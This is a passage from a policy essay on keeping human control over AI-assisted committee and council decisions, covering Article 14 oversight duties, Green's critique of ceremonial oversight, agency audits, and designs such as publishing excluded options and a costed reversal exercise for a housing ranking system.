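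The draft guidelines also reflect the power of a shortlist. A supplier can claim an exemption for a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting documents into fixed folders, but normally not for a system that scores or ranks material, or labels it "useful" or "less useful". Adding a human reviewer isn't enough to exempt such a system. But these tests apply only to uses already on the list. The housing committee's system is probably on it, because the list includes systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services. The clerk's system isn't on the list, because it ranks proposals instead of people.

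Since August 2026, organisations have had to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, as Legal 500 notes. This rule should cover an AI facilitator, but perhaps not an AI-generated shortlist that members receive on paper.

### Green's objection to oversight duties

Extending Article 14 to committees and consultations might not help much. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do the overseeing the policies expect of them. Green also concluded that, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, give officials a false sense of security, and help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility.

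Suppose the council is nervous about buying a ranking system with a poor record. The supplier points out that an officer will approve every ranking, so the council buys it. The officer has two minutes for each applicant and misses most of the errors. When families complain, the supplier blames the officer, the officer blames the workload, and the council replies that a human reviewed every case. Without the promise of oversight, the council might not have bought the system. Green repeated the point about workload in 2025, telling the *Financial Times* that overseers have tight schedules and many cases, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

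Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after a democratic body had reviewed and approved both. To test its oversight, the housing department could hide 40 wrong rankings among 400 and count how many its officers caught. If they caught only nine, councillors would have good reason to refuse approval.

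Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it requires effective oversight and explicitly mentions over-reliance, so an officer who approves everything would not satisfy it. But this depends on being able to tell effective oversight from ceremonial oversight. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), clear standards for this are still a challenge, including how to tell whether overseers recognise their own automation bias, and compliance testing is likely to be complex.

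The evidence on whether people can oversee AI is also more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Reviewers in the Scottish pilot, who had short texts and a fixed list of themes, often corrected the AI tool's choices. The participants who followed unanimous AI advisers into wrong answers about people's incomes had a much harder task. This variation weakens the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it supports Green's demand for evidence about the particular task before an agency relies on human oversight.

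Democratic review could also become a formality. Councillors who get a 90-page justification as the ninth item on an evening agenda may approve it much as the officer approves rankings. Councillors who review a system only before adoption also can't detect problems that appear later, when the supplier updates the model or the trained officers leave.

Better records would make it harder for anyone to shift the blame. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, distinguishes between documenting that oversight happened and being able to show what it involved. To show what it involved, the council would need to know what the officer saw on the screen and which version of the model had produced it.

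### Evaluating agency, and counting people

Moon and Boudreaux make four recommendations that apply to whole decision procedures. The first is "agency evaluations". Developers already test the capabilities and safety of new AI systems, but these tests do not cover how a system changes human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to measure when AI reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes which options reach the people who decide. In June 2026 Boudreaux told RAND that they were developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use with each new model.

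*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) uses AI-assisted methods to evaluate how well AI assistants support the agency of individual users. A high score would be little evidence that an assistant supports a committee's agency, because it can respect one member's choices while removing options that the other seven never see.

An audit of the model alone would miss much of this, because the result also depends on the instructions. To test the clerk's shortlist, researchers could run the forty proposals through the same system five times, each time with a different reasonable wording of "best". If the same three proposals always came top, the wording would hardly matter, but if ten different proposals appeared across the five lists, whoever wrote the instructions would have had a lot of control over the agenda. Giving five human clerks the same task would show whether that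 much variation was unusual.

The next recommendation is a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes areas, such as democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. The right minimum is hard to choose even for a small committee. If a committee has three people and two AI members that always vote alike, the AI pair wins under majority rule with the support of any one person, so requiring at least one human vote for every decision would change nothing. Requiring two human votes would stop the pair and one person from outvoting the other two people. But the pair could still block a plan that two people supported if the third person sided with the AI systems, because the plan would have only two votes out of five. The committee could remove that power by letting any two people decide, but then the AI votes would no longer count and the systems would just be advisers.

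A required minimum of human members also doesn't show whether the members chose from an AI shortlist or deferred to an AI adviser, because an all-human committee meets any such minimum.

### Watching the trend

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend tracking the human composition of decisive coalitions over time, because each change may not look alarming on its own. A committee might use AI to summarise its papers one year, rank proposals the next and draft motions in the third, while discussion falls from twelve minutes an item to four. A one-page log, updated every year, would show those changes together.

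The log takes little effort to keep, but the committee has to start it before adopting AI to have a baseline for comparison. If a low override rate attracts criticism, members could raise it by rejecting a few trivial recommendations every month while still accepting the important ones. The log is therefore more useful for deciding when to investigate than for deciding whether anything is wrong.

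The last recommendation is to assess whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux say this would require keeping expertise, institutional knowledge and ways to deliberate. A committee can work towards this with fairly ordinary designs.

### Nine designs for a committee

The table shows which of the six participation questions each design addresses. The costs are rough estimates, mostly for the invented committees. Most of the precedents come from outside AI, and only reading random samples comes from AI use in real public consultations.

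| Design | Question it serves | Likely cost | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish excluded options | Can members see what was left out? | Two or three pages for forty proposals | EU environmental reports describe alternatives the developer studied |
| Let members restore them | Can they add or restore options? | Longer meetings | US House members can force a vote on a stalled bill |
| Have people read a random sample | Can they see what was left out? | 15 hours for 300 short responses | The UK transport department's checks on CAT |
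| Record views before AI advice | Would different input have changed the outcome? | Ten minutes per member | Experiments with individuals |
| Get drafts from several models | Can they see what was left out? | Two or three drafts to read instead of one | Experiments with panels of AI advisers |
| Set expiry dates | Can they reopen the matter? | A renewal vote, and perhaps dearer short contracts | Expiry clauses in US surveillance law |
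| Practise without the system | Can they reopen the matter? | About £1,900 for the exercise below | Hospitals rehearse for computer failures |
| Retain skilled staff | Have they the time and skill to judge differently? | 300 hours a year to rank one housing application in ten | Teachers' own grades in England in 2020 |
| Buy on terms that permit exit | Can they reopen the matter? | Possibly a higher price | EU law lets cloud customers switch supplier |

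Publishing a list of what the system excluded would have fixed the simplest fault in the bequest decision. Members should get the list early, with a short reason for each exclusion. A clerk could defeat the purpose by sending 4,000 unsorted lines the night before, or by listing only weak alternatives that make the shortlist look good.

Members who can see the repair workshop on that list also need a way to vote on it. The rules could let any two of the seven put an excluded option back on the ballot. If one member were enough, all forty proposals might return, and if five were required, the rule would rarely help a minority. In the US House of Representatives, a majority of all members must sign a petition to force a bill out of committee, and few petitions succeed. In the formal models, whoever proposes last has the most power, so the right to restore an option should continue until the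 final vote.

For consultations, people can check the AI's work by reading a random sample of the responses without seeing how the AI labelled them. A sample of 300 can reveal that the AI missed a main theme, but it would probably not include a rare point such as the carer's about hospital stays. The check loses most of its value if readers see the AI's labels first and only confirm them.

Election officials in Colorado have used a stronger version of this check since 2017. They compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine's record, and they examine more ballots if the sample doesn't support the reported result strongly enough. A department could likewise read more responses when its first sample shows a problem. For example, if five of the first 300 responses made a point missing from the AI's list, officials would read another 600.

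An easier measure is to have each member write down a choice and a reason before the AI system's recommendation arrives. Boudreaux does this in his own work and told RAND that he worries he will tend to accept whatever a model produces. But it doesn't stop deference. Participants in the panel experiment also gave an answer first, and they still usually switched when a unanimous panel disagreed with them. The record would at least show the committee how many members changed their choice and in which direction, unless everyone learns to write "no firm view".

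Drafts from several models can reveal an option or argument that one model left out. They can also make members more confident in a mistake, because people trust advisers that agree, and models with similar training may share the same mistake. It would be safer to show members where the drafts differ and to avoid presenting agreement as a unanimous vote.

An expiry date ends the system's role on a set day unless the group votes to renew it. A deadline for reconsidering a decision, by contrast, leaves an agenda setter's power intact. Expiry dates usually fail because renewal becomes automatic. The US Congress set several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. A vote to renew would mean more if the group first had to see a costed plan for working without the system.

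That plan needs people who still know how to do the work. The council could have staff rank one housing application in ten by hand, which would take 300 hours a year at half an hour each. Keeping skilled staff may also benefit others. In a theoretical model from MIT, people's own efforts to learn add to a community's shared knowledge, and very accurate AI can leave society worse off by discouraging those efforts. But a council could keep its experts in name only, by giving them nothing to do except approve the system's rankings.

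The contract affects how easily the council can leave its supplier. A good contract would let the council export its records and ranking criteria in a format other software can read, with a few months' help during the change. A right to export data can turn out to be useless if nobody has tested it, so the council should run a full export every year and check that the files open.

These designs depend on one another. If members can see which options were excluded but have no right to restore them, they can't act on what they learn. Retained staff can't take over if the supplier holds the records. If a small committee could afford only two designs, it should probably publish the exclusions and let members restore them, since that addresses agenda control at very little cost.

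### A reversal exercise

Suppose the housing committee has now trained two officers, who normally do other work, to rank applications by hand. The committee wants to know whether they could replace the AI system, so it agrees in advance on the terms of an exercise to test this.

| Term | What the committee agrees |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The council's auditor checks 50 AI rankings a month. If more than five are in the wrong priority band, the committee must suspend the system. For the exercise, the auditor announces one Monday, without warning, that this has happened. |
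| Task | Rank 120 recent applications, about a week's worth, without seeing the AI's rankings. Both officers rank 30 of them independently. |
| Deadline | 5 p.m. on Friday |
| Responsible people | The head of housing runs the exercise, the committee's chair orders the suspension, and the auditor chooses the applications and marks the result. |
| Pass mark | The officers rank at least 110 applications, they agree on at least 24 of the 30 that both rank, and the council can read its exported records within one working day. |
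| If they fail | The committee gets a repair plan within a month and repeats the exercise within six months. If the officers fail again, the system's authority to rank ends after a further three months unless the committee votes publicly to keep it. |

Ranking 120 applications once and 30 of them again requires 150 assessments. At half an hour each, they take 75 hours, a full working week for each of the two officers. At £25 an hour, the officers' time costs £1,875.

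The committee left how often the officers agree with the AI out of the pass mark. If the exercise is a rehearsal for a time when the system is wrong, officers should not lose marks for spotting its errors. Agreement between the two officers is a fairer test, but they might both make the same mistake, so the auditor should also check a few of their rankings against the committee's written priorities.

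Suppose the officers finish 84 applications by Friday and agree on 26 of the 30. The supplier takes three days to send the records. The officers have passed on consistency but failed on speed and access. The committee adds a requirement to the next contract that the supplier export the records within a day, and it gives the officers an hour's practice each week. Six months later the officers rank 112 applications, agree on 25 and get the records in four hours, so they pass.

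The officers could keep up with new applications, at about 60 hours a week between them, but only by leaving their usual work undone. A realistic report would list that work and who would do it. The exercise can't show whether the committee would be willing to suspend the system during a housing crisis while the supplier warned of delays.

The exercise uses recent applications that the system has already ranked, so a slow or inconsistent week doesn't affect real applicants. This also makes the exercise easier, because nobody phones to ask about an application. Once the officers have passed, the committee could try a small live exercise with applications that are not urgent. The auditor picks the date and the cases, because the exercise would become a formality if the head of housing knew the date or chose simple cases. The committee agrees the pass mark in advance, because changing it after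 seeing the results would be just as bad.

An exercise every six months would cost £3,750 a year in officers' time. That may be too much for a committee that uses AI only to tidy its minutes, but it seems reasonable for one that decides who gets a home. A committee that can't afford the exercise should at least know that it is relying on an untested reversal.

### When a human minimum makes things worse

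Requiring a person to take part can make decisions worse. Suppose an AI system puts 90 of every 100 housing applicants in the right band. An officer who reviews its work overrules it 12 times, correcting five errors and moving seven applicants out of the right band. Only 88 applicants are now in the right band, and everyone has waited longer. A council that judged the review by the number of overrides might still think it was working well.

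A legal minimum of human review can also reduce participation. If the law required a person to read every response to a consultation, 50,000 responses at three minutes each would take 2,500 hours. A department without the money for this might replace its open questions with tick-boxes, which would have hidden the objections to the disability benefit changes. The OECD lists fear of "getting AI wrong" among the reasons governments hold back, and warns that delay leads to avoidable losses. In emergencies, delay could lead to deaths, for example if a dispatcher had to approve every ambulance the system sent. The exceptions to the two-person check in Article 14 reflect a similar concern that a safeguard can be disproportionate.

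These are good arguments against involving a person in every case, but much weaker ones against human control of the priorities. The figure of 88 correct rankings depends on everyone already agreeing what a correct ranking is. Someone had to decide whether overcrowding matters more than years on the waiting list, and that decision can't be made by measuring accuracy. Delay also does less harm in setting priorities, because the committee does this once a year and can spend an evening on it.

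A committee could leave 6,000 rankings to the system while still setting the priorities, checking the system regularly and keeping the power to suspend it. The human minimum would then apply to the rules and to decisions that are hard to undo, such as evictions. But members might approve a rule so vague that it leaves the real choice to the system. "Greatest need first", for example, could favour a family in a damp flat or a single man sleeping in his car. Before voting, the committee could have the applications ranked under both readings. If 300 applicants change bands, the members still have a decision to make and could start by looking at those cases.
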